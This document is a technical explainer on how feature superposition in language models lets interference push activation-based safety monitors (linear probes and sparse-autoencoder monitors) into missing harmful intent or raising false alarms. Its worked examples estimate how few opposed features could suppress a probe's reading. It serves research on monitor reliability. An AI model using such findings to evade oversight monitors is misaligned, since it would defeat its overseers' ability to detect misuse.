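# Superposition interference and the reliability of activation-based safety monitors

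## What activation monitors measure and why features overlap

An activation monitor uses a language model's internal state to detect what the model is processing. For each token (a word or piece of a word), every layer of the model produces a long list of numbers called an activation. The monitor uses these numbers to compute a score for a concept its operator wants to catch, such as intent to break into a computer system. If the score passes a threshold, the operator can block the reply or send the conversation for closer review.

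The usual alternative to an activation monitor is a text monitor, a second language model that reads the first model's inputs and outputs. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) explains that text monitors can be precise, but every call adds cost and delay, while an activation monitor reuses computation the model has already done and can score each token as it arrives. Cost is also the main argument in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), which describes work that contributed to the monitors Google DeepMind runs on its Gemini models. *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* (Oldfield, Im and colleagues, 2026) discusses a more ambitious hope, that activations hold signs of deception or hidden objectives that never appear in the text.

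A monitor works only if its score tracks the concept it is meant to detect, and the score may not always do so. Networks seem to store many more concepts than their activations have dimensions, so the concepts' representations overlap, and the presence of one concept shifts the score for another. An input might therefore cause a monitor to miss a concept that is present or detect one that is absent.

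### Features as directions

An activation of *d* numbers is an arrow in a space of *d* dimensions. Researchers model each concept the network represents as a feature: a fixed direction in that space, with a strength that varies from input to input. In the account of Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, on which most later work builds, the activation *h* is the sum of all feature directions *v*, each multiplied by its strength *a*:

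$$h = a_1 v_1 + a_2 v_2 + \dots + a_M v_M$$

The best-known evidence that models represent features as directions comes from word embeddings, where subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a vector near "queen". Later studies found directions for the language of a text and the state of a board game, and shifting activations along such directions changes what the model outputs. Treating each feature as a single direction is still an approximation. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, cites evidence that some models arrange days and months on circles, which no single direction captures.

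Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, separate two claims that earlier work often treated as one. Linear representation means that the activation is a sum of the kind described above. Linear accessibility means that, for each feature, a single weighted sum of the activation's numbers gives the feature's strength, to within a small error, on every input under consideration. A monitor that takes a weighted sum needs linear accessibility, which linear representation does not guarantee.

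A linear reading can recover a feature poorly even when the information is present, as a small example from Shi and colleagues shows. Two on/off features are stored in a single number, *h* = *a*₁ − *a*₂. The rule "positive means the first, negative means the second" is right on every input except those where both features are on and *h* is zero, which almost never happens if the features are rare. Yet the best linear reading of *h* explains only half the variance of either feature, however rare they are.

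### Superposition

A space of *d* dimensions can hold at most *d* mutually perpendicular directions. A model that represents more than *d* features in that space is using superposition, and some of the features' directions must overlap. Elhage and colleagues point to two facts that favor superposition despite this overlap. The number of *almost* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Most features are also sparse, meaning absent from most inputs, so overlapping features are seldom active together.

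"Toy Models of Superposition" demonstrated the effect by training a small network to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were active all the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, arranged in two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as the corners of a pentagon.

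Counting is enough to show that some superposition occurs in large language models. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) note in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* that Llama 3 8B has activations of 4,096 numbers and a vocabulary of more than 128,000 tokens, each with its own output direction. With only 4,096 dimensions, those directions cannot all be perpendicular. Nobody has a full list of the more abstract features that safety monitors target, so superposition among them remains a well-supported hypothesis.

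The simplest useful example, again from Shi and colleagues, puts three features in a plane, with directions of length 1 at 120° to each other. The overlap of two directions is their dot product, which is −1/2 for every pair here. If only one feature is active, at strength 1, measuring along each direction gives 1 for that feature and −1/2 for the other two. A network that sets negative readings to zero then recovers all three strengths exactly from an activation of only two numbers. If all three features are equally active, their contributions cancel and the activation is zero, so no method can distinguish this input from one with no active features from the activation alone.

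### The readout equation

Between those extremes lies the case that matters for monitoring. Measure an activation along the direction of feature *j*, and the result, as Stevinson and colleagues write it, is

$$\text{reading}_j = v_j \cdot h = a_j + \sum_{i \neq j} a_i \,(v_j \cdot v_i)$$

The first term is the strength of feature *j*. The sum is interference, to which each other active feature contributes its strength times its overlap with feature *j*.

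If feature 1 in the triangle stands for harmful intent and the alarm threshold is 0.5, an input with harmful intent at strength 1 and no other features gives a reading of 1 and triggers the alarm. Adding feature 2 at strength 1.2 lowers the reading to 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. The monitor then misses harmful intent that is as strong as before, an error called suppression. The harmful intent can still be recovered from the activation if strengths cannot be negative and at most two features are active, because only one combination of features then produces this activation, and it includes harmful intent at strength 1. Finding that combination is called sparse recovery, and a single weighted sum cannot do it.

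Spoofing is the opposite error, an alarm for a concept that is absent. The triangle cannot produce it because all its overlaps are negative. In the pentagon, neighbouring directions overlap by about 0.31, so an absent feature gets a reading of 0.62 when both its neighbours are active at strength 1.

Overlaps this large arise because there are only two dimensions. In 4,096 dimensions, two random directions typically overlap by about 0.016, so any serious interference would have to come from many small contributions adding up. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) argues that in image classifiers the total can be large even when each contribution is negligible. The table calculates the total for twenty other features, all at strength 1 and each with an overlap of magnitude 0.03.

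| Harmful intent | Signs of the twenty overlaps | Interference | Reading | Result at threshold 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | random | typically within ±0.13 | about 0.87 to 1.13 | correct alarm |
| 1 | all negative | −0.6 | 0.4 | miss (suppression) |
| 0 | all positive | +0.6 | 0.6 | false alarm (spoofing) |

The active features' contributions mostly cancel when their signs are random. To cross the threshold, they have to push the reading in the same direction, so which features are active matters more than how many. Interference can also be useful. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) describes networks that arrange correlated features so that each reinforces the other's reading.

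The equation assumes that the monitor measures along the feature's own direction, but it can measure along a different one. Garg and colleagues give the example of "cat" and "happy" features whose directions overlap. Each can be read without error by a probe whose direction is perpendicular to the other feature's. In general, interference depends on the overlap between the monitor's direction and the other features' directions. Once features outnumber dimensions, no set of probes can eliminate the interference for all of them. Training a probe on labelled examples tends to find a direction that works for the feature combinations in those examples, but it does not select for one that works for combinations the examples lack.

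### Linear probes, sparse autoencoders and thresholds

The simplest activation monitor is a linear probe. Kramár and colleagues define one that takes a weighted sum of each token's activation, averages over the tokens, adds a constant, converts the result to a score between 0 and 1, and raises an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold. Training picks the weights that best separate labelled harmful and harmless texts. The readout equation applies to each token, with the learned weights in place of *v*ⱼ. It fits more complex monitors less exactly. For example, Alfano and colleagues built a small recurrent network of about 350,000 parameters that carries information forward from earlier tokens, so interference enters its input but doesn't translate directly into its score.

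Another design starts from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that learns to rewrite each activation as a combination of a few directions from a large learned set, its dictionary. Researchers inspect the learned features afterwards and pick out those that seem to track something dangerous, so they don't have to name the concepts in advance. A monitor can use one such feature or combine several. *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) builds a typical monitor of this kind by training a linear probe on the SAE features of 900 harmful and 900 benign prompts, with a penalty that favours using few features. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) compares this approach with probing raw activations and with asking a language model.

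Interference can also affect an SAE, even though its purpose is to separate overlapping features. The standard design computes each feature's strength by taking a weighted sum of the activation and then applying a simple cut-off. The sum picks up interference just as a probe does, and whether the cut-off removes it depends on which features are present.

Both designs need a threshold, which operators normally set by limiting the rate of false alarms. Alfano and colleagues allow their monitor to flag at most 5% of benign conversations in a validation set, and the SAE monitor above has the same target for benign prompts. The miss rate is then the share of harmful inputs that score below the threshold.

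A monitor can usually score unsafe attempts above safe ones and still miss them at a strict alarm threshold. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, tested a monitor on AI agents that had read tool results with planted instructions. A random unsafe attempt outscored a random safe one about 92% of the time. At the threshold for 5% false alarms, the monitor caught none of the 38 cases with an unsafe attempt. The sample is small, but false alarms accumulate whenever a monitor checks a task repeatedly, which is a general reason to set strict thresholds. If each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm and a harmless task involves ten independent checks, about 40% of harmless tasks will trigger at least one.

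Whether interference changes a monitor's decision depends on how far the reading is from the threshold. A strict limit on false alarms raises the threshold, bringing it closer to the scores of harmful inputs. It then takes more interference to spoof the monitor and less to suppress a detection.

### Four conditions for a blind monitor

Overlapping features always interfere with each other to some degree. This interference makes a monitor miss a harmful request only if four conditions hold for the same input.

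1. Enough overlap exists. The other features must be able to move the reading across the threshold. Elhage and colleagues measure this in toy networks by projecting every other feature onto the direction in question, squaring the results and adding them up. A total of 1 or more means that some group of other features can activate the direction as strongly as its own feature does. In a language model, where the full set of features is unknown, researchers can only estimate or bound the effect.

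2. A real input can produce the needed co-activation, that is, the right features active together at the right strengths. Someone trying to evade a monitor chooses words, and the words set the strengths only indirectly, through all the layers in between. Stevinson and colleagues argue that sparsity keeps interference manageable on natural inputs, while a deliberately built input can activate combinations that natural data never contains. Their evidence concerns adversarial examples, inputs altered slightly so that a network misclassifies them although their true class is unchanged, in synthetic tasks and image classifiers. Pixel values can shift by tiny amounts. Text changes a whole token at a time.

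3. The model still understands the harmful request and acts on it. In the triangle with all three features active, the monitor reads zero, but so would every later layer of the network, and there would be no harmful request left to answer. A dangerous input has to fool the monitor while leaving the request usable by the model. Evidence on this point needs care, because a monitor's reading of an input and the model's eventual behaviour are different targets, as *Latent Safety Probes* (2026) stresses. A low reading can also have a duller cause than interference: the feature itself may be weaker. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) reports that many of the SAE features it selected in Llama 3.1 8B were less active when a harmful request came inside a jailbreak, a prompt written to get round a model's refusals. That could reflect a drop in the features' own strength,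 interference in the SAE's reading of them, or both, and the observation does not separate the two.

4. No other signal gives the input away. Operators rarely have to rely on one probe. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) recommends probes as a cheap first stage that passes suspicious conversations to costlier checks. Kramár and colleagues use two thresholds: below the lower one the input passes, above the upper one it counts as harmful, and in between a language model reads the text and decides. Interference that only drags a score into the middle band therefore hands the input to a reader that the overlap in that layer does not affect in the same way. A second look at the activations may help too. Oldfield and colleagues trained monitors to predict whether a hint or a planted instruction had changed a model's answer. Monitors that saw the same exchange replayed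 in a different format, or under an added system prompt, did nearly as well as those with the original activations, which led the best of these alternatives by at most 0.014 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Spoofing a probe requires less than hiding a request from it, because the input is harmless and the attack doesn't depend on the model carrying out a hidden request. Feature overlap and a suitable combination of features are enough to trigger a probe that works alone. A second stage that reads the text can clear the false alarm, but it uses the extra computation that the probe was meant to save.

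## How far overlapping features can shift a linear probe

It takes many active features to push a linear probe's reading across the threshold if the features are selected independently of their directions, but far fewer if someone can pick features that all push the reading the same way.

### The price of reading features linearly

Garg and colleagues ask how many dimensions *d* an activation needs to store *m* features, of which at most *k* are active at once with strengths between −1 and 1. They require the error to stay below a tolerance ε for every feature and every combination of *k* active features.

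If any algorithm can be used to read the features, about *k* log(*m*/*k*) dimensions are enough. This result comes from compressed sensing, the study of sparse recovery. One such algorithm looks at the combinations of feature strengths that would produce the observed activation and picks the one with the smallest total strength. A rough intuition for the number of dimensions is that specifying which *k* of the *m* features are active takes about *k* log(*m*/*k*) bits.

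If each feature has to be read by a linear probe, the price goes up. Garg and colleagues prove an upper and a lower bound that nearly meet, leaving out constants that depend on ε:

$$\frac{k^2}{\log k}\,\log\frac{m}{k} \;\lesssim\; d_{\text{linear}} \;\lesssim\; k^2 \log m$$

Requiring features to be linearly accessible limits how many can be active together, but the number stored can still grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. Doubling the number of active features, *k*, roughly doubles the dimensions that sparse recovery needs and quadruples the dimensions that linear probes need. Ignoring logarithmic factors, linear probes are therefore safe up to about √*d* active features, while sparse recovery is safe up to a number proportional to *d*. In their survey, Shi and colleagues compare the two limits and attribute the gap to the type of decoder.

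### Where the square comes from

The upper bound has a short proof. Suppose the feature directions are random, with every entry equal to plus or minus 1/√*d*, and each probe points along its own feature. The chance that two such directions overlap by more than μ is at most 2exp(−*d*μ²/2). Once *d* reaches roughly 4 log *m*/μ², probably no pair among the *m* features overlaps by more than μ. The interference from *k* active features is then at most *k*μ, so keeping it below ε means setting μ = ε/*k*, which requires about 4*k*² log *m*/ε² dimensions. The *k*² appears because random overlaps shrink only as 1/√*d*, so making them *k* times smaller takes *k*² times as many dimensions.

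To prove the lower bound, Garg and colleagues have to show that it holds for every arrangement of features and probes. They use an *m*-by-*m* table whose entry in row *i* and column *j* is the response of probe *i* to feature *j*. The diagonal entries must be close to 1, and the other entries are the interference. Because the probes read an activation of *d* numbers, the table has rank at most *d*, which means at most *d* of its rows are linearly independent.

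A 2003 theorem by Noga Alon shows that a matrix with ones on the diagonal and only tiny entries elsewhere must have high rank. If *d* is too small, some off-diagonal entry must therefore exceed ε/*k*. One interfering pair of features would do little harm, but the same argument applies to any subset of about *m*/(4*k* + 1) features, so every subset of that size contains such a pair.

The last step uses a graph in which a line joins any two features that interfere. Turán's theorem gives the minimum number of lines in a graph where every subset of features of a certain size contains at least one line. Here that minimum is high enough that some probe must respond to at least 2*k* other features, by more than ε/*k* each. At least *k* of those responses have the same sign, so when those *k* features are active together, the reading is wrong by more than ε.

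### Moving the probe, or adding a bias

The lower bound holds for probes that point in any direction, including those turned away from their own features, as in the "cat" and "happy" example. Garg and colleagues give an extreme case. They take a set of nearly perpendicular vectors *c*₁, *c*₂, … and two more, *p* and *q*. Feature *i* gets the direction *c*ᵢ + λ*p*, and its probe gets *c*ᵢ + λ*q*. When λ is large, all the features point almost the same way, all the probes point almost the same way, and each probe is nearly perpendicular to the feature it reads. The readings are still accurate because the terms involving *p* and *q* add almost nothing, leaving mainly the dot product of *c*ᵢ with itself. This construction requires long vectors, because if features and probes all have length close to 1 and the error is small, each probe has to point nearly along its own feature. Where the vectors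 can be longer, a probe's learned weights need not resemble the direction of the concept it detects.

For a known set of directions, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, give the best probe explicitly. Among all probes that read their own feature at exactly 1, the one with the least total squared interference is proportional to

$$\Big(\sum_j v_j v_j^{\top}\Big)^{-1} v_i$$

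This probe tilts away from the parts of the space where other features crowd together. Tilting can reduce interference for an individual feature in a crowded region, but it can't reduce it much for all features at once. For any set of probes calibrated in this way, the average squared response to another feature is at least (*m* − *d*)/(*d*(*m* − 1)), which is close to 1/*d* when features far outnumber dimensions. With a million features in 4,096 dimensions, the root-mean-square response can't fall below 0.01559. It is only slightly higher, at 0.01563, when the feature directions are random and each probe points along its own feature. The bound applies only to calibrated probes, because halving a probe's weights halves both the interference and the signal.

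A monitor only has to detect whether a concept is present, which is easier than measuring its strength. It can also add a constant (a bias) to its weighted sum and apply an activation function such as the ReLU, which sets negative values to zero. Garg and colleagues show that these differences change the lower bound by at most a constant factor. Adding a constant shifts all readings equally, and an increasing activation function never reverses their order. If an input without the feature reads higher than an input with it, no threshold can classify both correctly, before or after these operations. Such inputs exist when *d* is too small, because some probe then has *k* interfering features that contribute more than 1/*k* each, and together they move its reading as far as the monitored feature does.

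Garg and colleagues leave two-layer decoders as an open question. Their bound therefore applies to linear probes, and we can infer little from it about monitors like the small recurrent network that Alfano and colleagues built.

### When the active set ignores the directions

Accuracy on every combination of features is a severe requirement, since ordinary text makes no effort to find the worst one. Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, works out what a weaker requirement costs. Fix the set of active features, draw the directions at random, and ask how often any reading is wrong by more than ε. If the activation contains no noise, the chance of failure is at most δ as long as

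$$d \;\geq\; \frac{2k}{\varepsilon^2}\,\ln\frac{2m}{\delta}$$

The requirement now grows with *k* instead of *k*². The overlap between two random directions is as likely to be positive as negative, and its variance is 1/*d*. The sum of *k* overlaps, each weighted by a feature strength of at most 1, has a variance of at most *k*/*d*, so interference is typically about √(*k*/*d*). If all the overlaps had the same sign, it would be about *k*/√*d*. The logarithm of *m* appears because the guarantee covers the readings of all *m* features at once. In the full theorem, random noise in the activation also counts toward the error allowance.

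Vompa also checked the formula in simulations with 2 to 24 active features, dictionaries of 512 to 4,096 features and activations of 64 to 512 numbers, running 40,000 trials per setting. As failures became rarer, their observed rate approached that predicted by a normal approximation. The same contrast appeared earlier in hyperdimensional computing, which represents symbols as long random vectors. According to *A Theoretical Perspective on Hyperdimensional Computing* (2020), strictly limiting all overlaps requires the dimension to grow with the square of the set size, while decoding any given set with high probability requires only linear growth.

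A safety monitor needs even less, because it reads one feature and can ignore errors in the rest, so the log *m* drops out. The table gives each bound for a million random directions in 4,096 dimensions, with probes along the features' own directions, an error below 0.5 and a failure chance of about 1%.

| Readings that must be accurate | Active sets covered | Growth of *d* | Active features allowed |
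|---|---|---|---|
| All features | Every possible set | *k*² log *m* | about 4 |
| All features | A set chosen without regard to the directions | *k* log *m* | 26 |
| One monitored feature | A set chosen without regard to the directions | *k* | 96 |

These are sufficient conditions, so a probe may do better than the last column suggests.

### Why a chosen set falls outside the guarantee

Vompa's guarantee requires the active set to be fixed before the directions are drawn, and the strengths to be independent of the directions. For any given set, almost every draw of the directions is harmless, but that doesn't mean almost every draw is harmless for all sets at once. A deployed model has only one draw, which it uses for every input.

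Someone who knows the directions can search for a set of features that fails. There are about 10⁴⁴² ways to choose 100 features from a million, so even if each set had only a one-in-a-billion chance of failing, we would expect about 10⁴³³ bad sets. A bound that covers every set must divide the allowed failure chance δ by the number of sets. The logarithm of that number is about *k* log(*m*/*k*), which multiplies the *k* already in the formula, so the formula contains *k*² again. Vompa fixes the active set to avoid this penalty.

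The independence assumption can also fail without an adversary, since networks may arrange correlated features to reinforce each other. Vompa gives the example of "Christmas" and "December". "Christmas in July" is also a legitimate combination, but its features don't reinforce each other in this way.

The theorem also does not directly apply to any particular model, because its probability is taken over the directions and the active set together, as Borobia and colleagues point out about a similar result of their own. A guarantee for one fixed dictionary needs additional assumptions about its overlaps, which a trained dictionary may not satisfy. Linear growth in *k* is therefore a reasonable expectation for natural text, but no one has proved it for a language model, and Vompa calls the connection to real models speculative.

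### A worked example

Suppose an activation has 4,096 numbers and can represent a million features, each with a random direction. A probe measures the activation along the direction for harmful intent while a hundred other features are active, each at strength 1.

Each overlap has a standard deviation of 1/√4096 = 1/64. If the hundred features are unrelated to the probe's direction, their total interference has a standard deviation of √100/64, or about 0.16. With harmful intent at strength 1 and a threshold of 0.5, the probe misses only when interference reaches −0.5, or 3.2 standard deviations below zero, which happens in about one in 1,500 such inputs. At a threshold of 0.8, interference would cause a miss in about one in ten.

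If the hundred features are instead the ones most opposed to the probe, the shift is much larger. Among a million draws from a normal distribution, the lowest hundred average 3.96 standard deviations below the mean. The features' total contribution is therefore −100 × 3.96/64, or about −6.2. In magnitude, this is about forty times the typical interference and six times the signal.

The normal distribution provides a check on this result. About a hundred of a million normal draws fall below −3.72 standard deviations, and the lowest is typically near −4.9, so the total must lie between −5.8 and −7.6. The overlaps of random directions are only approximately normal, but with 4,096 dimensions the approximation is accurate to within a few percent even this far into the tail.

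Far fewer than a hundred features can cancel the signal. The overlaps of the fifteen most opposed features average −4.4 standard deviations and together contribute −1.03, which lowers a reading of 1 to about zero. Seven or eight of these features are enough to lower it below a threshold of 0.5. Because random overlaps are symmetric, the seven or eight most *aligned* features would raise the reading of an absent concept to the threshold.

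The number needed to cancel the signal responds quite differently to different assumptions:

| Change to the example | Opposed features needed to cancel the signal |
|---|---|
| None | 15 |
| 100,000 features instead of a million | 17 |
| 16,384 dimensions instead of 4,096 | 31 |
| Other features at strength 0.5 | 31 |
| Harmful intent at strength 3 | 47 |

The number of features the model stores, which nobody knows, has little effect on how far overlapping features can shift a probe. The number of dimensions matters more, but the number of overlapping features needed to shift the probe by a given amount grows only with its square root, so quadrupling the dimensions roughly doubles that number. The relative strength of the features has the most direct effect, but the theory is least informative about it.

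The example is idealised. Its directions are random, unlike those a model learns from correlated data, and its active features are equally strong. Most importantly, it assumes that someone can activate any fifteen features out of a million and nothing else. The fifteen most opposed features would be an arbitrary collection of concepts, and there may be no text that activates them all together.

The example also leaves out normalisation, in which many language models rescale an activation to a standard length. Vompa notes that rescaling changes signal and interference by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same. However, a monitor's threshold doesn't rescale with them. If the monitor reads the activation after normalisation, each additional active feature tends to shrink the reading for harmful intent, even if that feature doesn't overlap with the probe.

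### Which features the bound exposes

The lower bound that Garg and colleagues prove applies to all *m* features together. If *d* is too small, at least one probe must fail on some input, but the proof establishes this by counting and doesn't identify which concept that probe reads. A model could reserve one dimension for harmful intent and pack every other feature into the remaining 4,095. The bound for those other features would barely change, while a probe for harmful intent would suffer no interference. The theorem therefore can't show that any particular monitored direction is exposed to interference, which leaves room for defences that protect a single direction.

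The bound does not settle the numerical example either, because it contains an unspecified constant and requires the number of features to be large compared with *k*³. For an error of 0.5 and a million features, that condition holds only up to 36 active features.

For each feature in a given dictionary, Borobia and colleagues calculate the largest number of active features at which a linear probe with the best possible weights and threshold still detects that feature correctly on every on/off combination. This limit depends on how easily the other features' directions can be combined, with coefficients between −1 and 1, to reproduce the feature's own direction. If small coefficients are enough, the limit is low. If no such combination exists, the limit is infinite and one probe works however many features are active. The exact calculation takes one optimisation problem per feature, and Borobia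 and colleagues ran it for toy networks with up to 800 features.

For larger dictionaries they use a cheaper bound based on a feature's leverage, a number between 0 and 1 that is low when the other features can easily reproduce its direction. Leverages always add up to *d*. If a feature's leverage ℓ is at most 1/2, every linear probe for it must fail on some combination once the number of active features reaches

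$$1 + \sqrt{\frac{(m-1)\,\ell}{1-\ell}}$$

In the worked example, the average leverage is 4,096 divided by a million, or about 0.004, which gives a limit of 65.1. At least one feature must have average leverage or less. So however a model arranges a million features in 4,096 dimensions, no linear probe can reliably detect that feature across all sets of up to 66 active features. With random directions, the leverages are nearly equal, so the same is true of practically every feature.

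This also limits how much better training could improve the probe in the example. A probe along the feature's own direction typically handles every set of up to about seven active features and fails on some sets of eight. A better-placed probe might handle more, but never as many as 66.

Real dictionaries are less evenly arranged than random ones. Borobia and colleagues applied the leverage bound to 40 matrices of feature directions from five model families: 24 from published SAEs and 16 from the internal layers of a language model. Each matrix had at least one feature for which every linear probe was certain to fail once enough features were active, and the number needed ranged from 13 to 45. A random dictionary of the same shape always needed more, by 4 to 40 features. The unevenness seems to come from what the models have learned. When the researchers compared SAEs trained on a small language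 model with SAEs trained by the same recipe on a randomly initialised copy, those from the copy were close to random in all ten layers.

These figures count every on/off combination, including many that no input may ever produce, and SAE directions that never become active still affect them. They also describe only the weakest feature in each dictionary, whatever concept it represents. In the small networks where Borobia and colleagues could calculate every limit exactly, low leverage poorly predicted which feature was weakest. At 200 dimensions, searching the features with the lowest leverage found the weakest one in only 6 of 20 networks trained with their main method.

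## Why sparse autoencoders misread unfamiliar combinations of features

Sparse recovery can handle many more active features than a linear probe because it searches for a set of features that explains the whole activation, instead of measuring one direction at a time. An SAE is also meant to explain the whole activation, but it calculates every feature's strength in a single step fitted to its training data. It can therefore fail on a combination of features missing from that data, even when the activation holds enough information to identify those features.

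### One activation, many codes

A code *a* is a list of strengths, one for each feature in the dictionary *V*, and *Va* is the activation it produces. When features outnumber dimensions, infinitely many codes produce the same activation. For example, the three directions in the triangle add up to zero, so raising all three strengths by the same amount doesn't change the activation. The codes (1, 1.2, 0) and (2, 2.2, 1) therefore produce identical activations.

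Sparse recovery picks the code with the fewest active features. A theorem in *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (2026) guarantees that a code is the unique sparsest one for its activation if its number of active features is less than half the size of the smallest group of dictionary directions that can cancel to zero. In the triangle, that group has three directions, so the theorem covers only codes with one active feature. With two active features, sparse recovery can fail, because features 1 and 2 at strength 1 give the same activation as feature 3 alone at strength −1. Ruling out negative strengths excludes that alternative, which is why sparse recovery could identify two active features in the earlier example.

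The theorem assumes an exact activation. Real activations also contain some noise that no dictionary explains, so different codes must give clearly different activations. The restricted isometry property (RIP) ensures this. A dictionary has the RIP of order *s* if, for some δ below 1, every code with at most *s* active features satisfies

$$(1-\delta)\,\lVert a\rVert^2 \;\leq\; \lVert Va\rVert^2 \;\leq\; (1+\delta)\,\lVert a\rVert^2$$

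where the double bars denote length. In other words, turning a sparse code into an activation roughly preserves its length.

To make codes with *k* active features unique, the property has to hold at order 2*k*. If two different codes with *k* active features gave the same activation, their difference would have at most 2*k* active features and an activation of zero, which the left-hand inequality forbids. If δ is small, a small amount of noise also changes the recovered code only slightly.

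Searching for the fewest features takes too long in a large dictionary, so practical algorithms minimise the features' total strength instead. Vompa cites a classical result that this method gives a stable answer if δ at order 2*k* is below about 0.41. Random directions meet such conditions with high probability once the number of dimensions is a modest multiple of *k* log(*m*/*k*).

### Too many features, or two that nearly coincide

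When too many features are active, the sparsest code may be the wrong one. Suppose that in the triangle, harmful intent is active at strength 0.6, feature 2 at 1.8 and feature 3 at 0.6. Subtracting 0.6 from each strength leaves the activation unchanged, so the sparsest explanation is feature 2 alone at strength 1.2. Sparse recovery therefore misses the harmful intent, and no algorithm could distinguish the two cases from the activation alone.

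The same limit exists in every dictionary. Any *d* + 1 directions in *d* dimensions are linearly dependent. By the condition in *Theory and Applications of Compressed Sensing* (2012), codes with *k* active features are therefore all guaranteed to be unique only if *k* is at most *d*/2. In 4,096 dimensions, that limit is 2,048 features, and an algorithm can reliably recover far fewer.

Two features with nearly the same direction are hard to tell apart even when few features are active. Suppose the directions for planning a break-in and investigating one overlap by 0.99. An activation with only the first feature at strength 1 is then just 0.14 away from an activation with only the second. Noise of 0.07 toward the second makes both explanations fit equally well. *Conditions for Unique Reconstruction of Sparse Signals Using Compressive Sensing Methods* (2017) describes the general case, in which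 the solution is unique in theory but very sensitive to noise.

*Sparsity-Aware Learning and Compressed Sensing* (2012) gives a bound on the restricted isometry constant δ in terms of overlap. If no two directions overlap by more than μ, then δ at order *k* is at most (*k* − 1)μ. Among a million random directions in 4,096 dimensions, the largest overlap is about 0.11, so the bound guarantees a unique sparse explanation for up to about five active features. If just one of the 500 billion pairs overlaps by 0.99, the guarantee covers only a single active feature. The bound is pessimistic because that pair does no harm on inputs where neither feature is a plausible explanation.

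Trained dictionaries contain extreme overlaps between directions. SAE feature strengths usually can't be negative, so an SAE needs two directions to represent a feature that can point either way. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) cites evidence that trained SAEs often contain a direction and its near-opposite, which nearly cancel when both are active at the same strength.

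### Solving each input separately

One standard method for sparse recovery is FISTA, the fast iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm. Given an activation *h* and a dictionary *V*, it looks for the code that minimises

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert h - Va\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i |a_i|$$

The first term measures how badly the code reproduces the activation, and the second penalises total strength. FISTA usually starts with all strengths at zero and repeats three steps:

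1. Subtract the activation that the current code would produce from the real one. The remainder is called the residual.
2. Measure the residual along every feature's direction and add a fraction of each result to that feature's strength.
3. Move every strength towards zero by a fixed amount, stopping at zero.

It also carries momentum from one round to the next, which speeds it up. A feature can become active in one round and inactive in a later one, so later rounds can correct early mistakes.

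The triangle shows why repetition helps. With harmful intent at strength 1 and feature 2 at 1.2, a direct measurement reads harmful intent as only 0.4. A simplified version of the algorithm, without momentum or the penalty, keeps strengths non-negative and adds two-thirds of each measurement to its estimates. Its estimates of harmful intent in the first four rounds are 0.27, 0.51, 0.67 and 0.78, and they approach 1. Each round removes the part of the activation that the code already explains, including the part of feature 2 that lowered the reading for harmful intent.

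### Encoding every input in one pass

A standard SAE replaces this loop with its encoder, which does a single round of weighted sums and cut-offs. O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024) prove in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* that such an encoder can't recover every sparse code exactly, even where exact recovery is possible.

The proof uses a table of how each feature's weighted sum responds to every feature. When one feature is active alone, its own sum must equal its strength, and all the others must be zero or negative so that the cut-off removes them. When two features are active together, each sum must still equal its own feature's strength, so neither feature can contribute to the other's sum. This holds for every pair, so each sum must respond only to its own feature. Such a table has as many independent rows as there are features. But the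 encoder receives only *d* numbers, so its table can have at most *d* independent rows, and it can't meet these requirements when there are more than *d* features.

The theorem is about recovering all codes, so an encoder may still do well on most inputs from a particular distribution. It also doesn't apply to encoders with several layers or iterations. O'Neill and colleagues simulated 16 features in 8 dimensions, with three active at a time, and gave each method the true dictionary. An encoder with a hidden layer recovered the feature strengths nearly 10% better than the standard encoder, measured by correlation, and optimising the strengths separately for each input did best.

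A one-pass encoder can't be right everywhere, and training determines where it goes wrong. Training minimises the average error on the training data, and a combination that never occurs there adds nothing to that average. Suppose the triangle's training data contains features 1 and 2 together and features 2 and 3 together, but never 1 and 3. The best weights for feature 1 are then perpendicular to feature 2's direction, so they read feature 1 perfectly whenever it appears with feature 2. When features 2 and 3 are active, the weighted sum is negative and the cut-off correctly sets it to zero.

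The encoder therefore reads feature 1 perfectly on every training example. But when features 1 and 3 occur together, a combination missing from the training data, the same weights measure feature 1's strength minus feature 3's. If both are equally strong, the reading is zero. The encoder has learned to rely on the two features not occurring together, and validation data from the same source would never reveal this.

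### Results on held-out pairs

Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, compare how many dimensions different methods need for a million features with *k* = 100 active at once. Sparse recovery needs about 920, while linear probes need about 20,000 under the bound that grows with *k*². A common activation size, 4,096 dimensions, lies between the two.

Both numbers come from formulas with the unknown constants set to one, so they indicate only the rough size of the gap. In the same study's simulations, the constant for sparse recovery was about 2, which would raise 920 to about 1,840, still below 4,096. The figure of 20,000 is also a worst-case requirement.

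Barin-Pacela and colleagues calculate how often a linear classifier fails on a held-out pair of features when three features lie in a plane. The classifier detects whether feature 1's strength exceeds 0.5, and it is perfect on the pairs it was trained on. When the directions are 120° apart and feature 1's direction is twice as long as the others, their formula gives an accuracy of 75% on the held-out pair. The classifier misses half the inputs above the threshold and raises no false alarms, because feature 3 lowers its reading in this geometry. Directions that overlap positively could produce false alarms instead.

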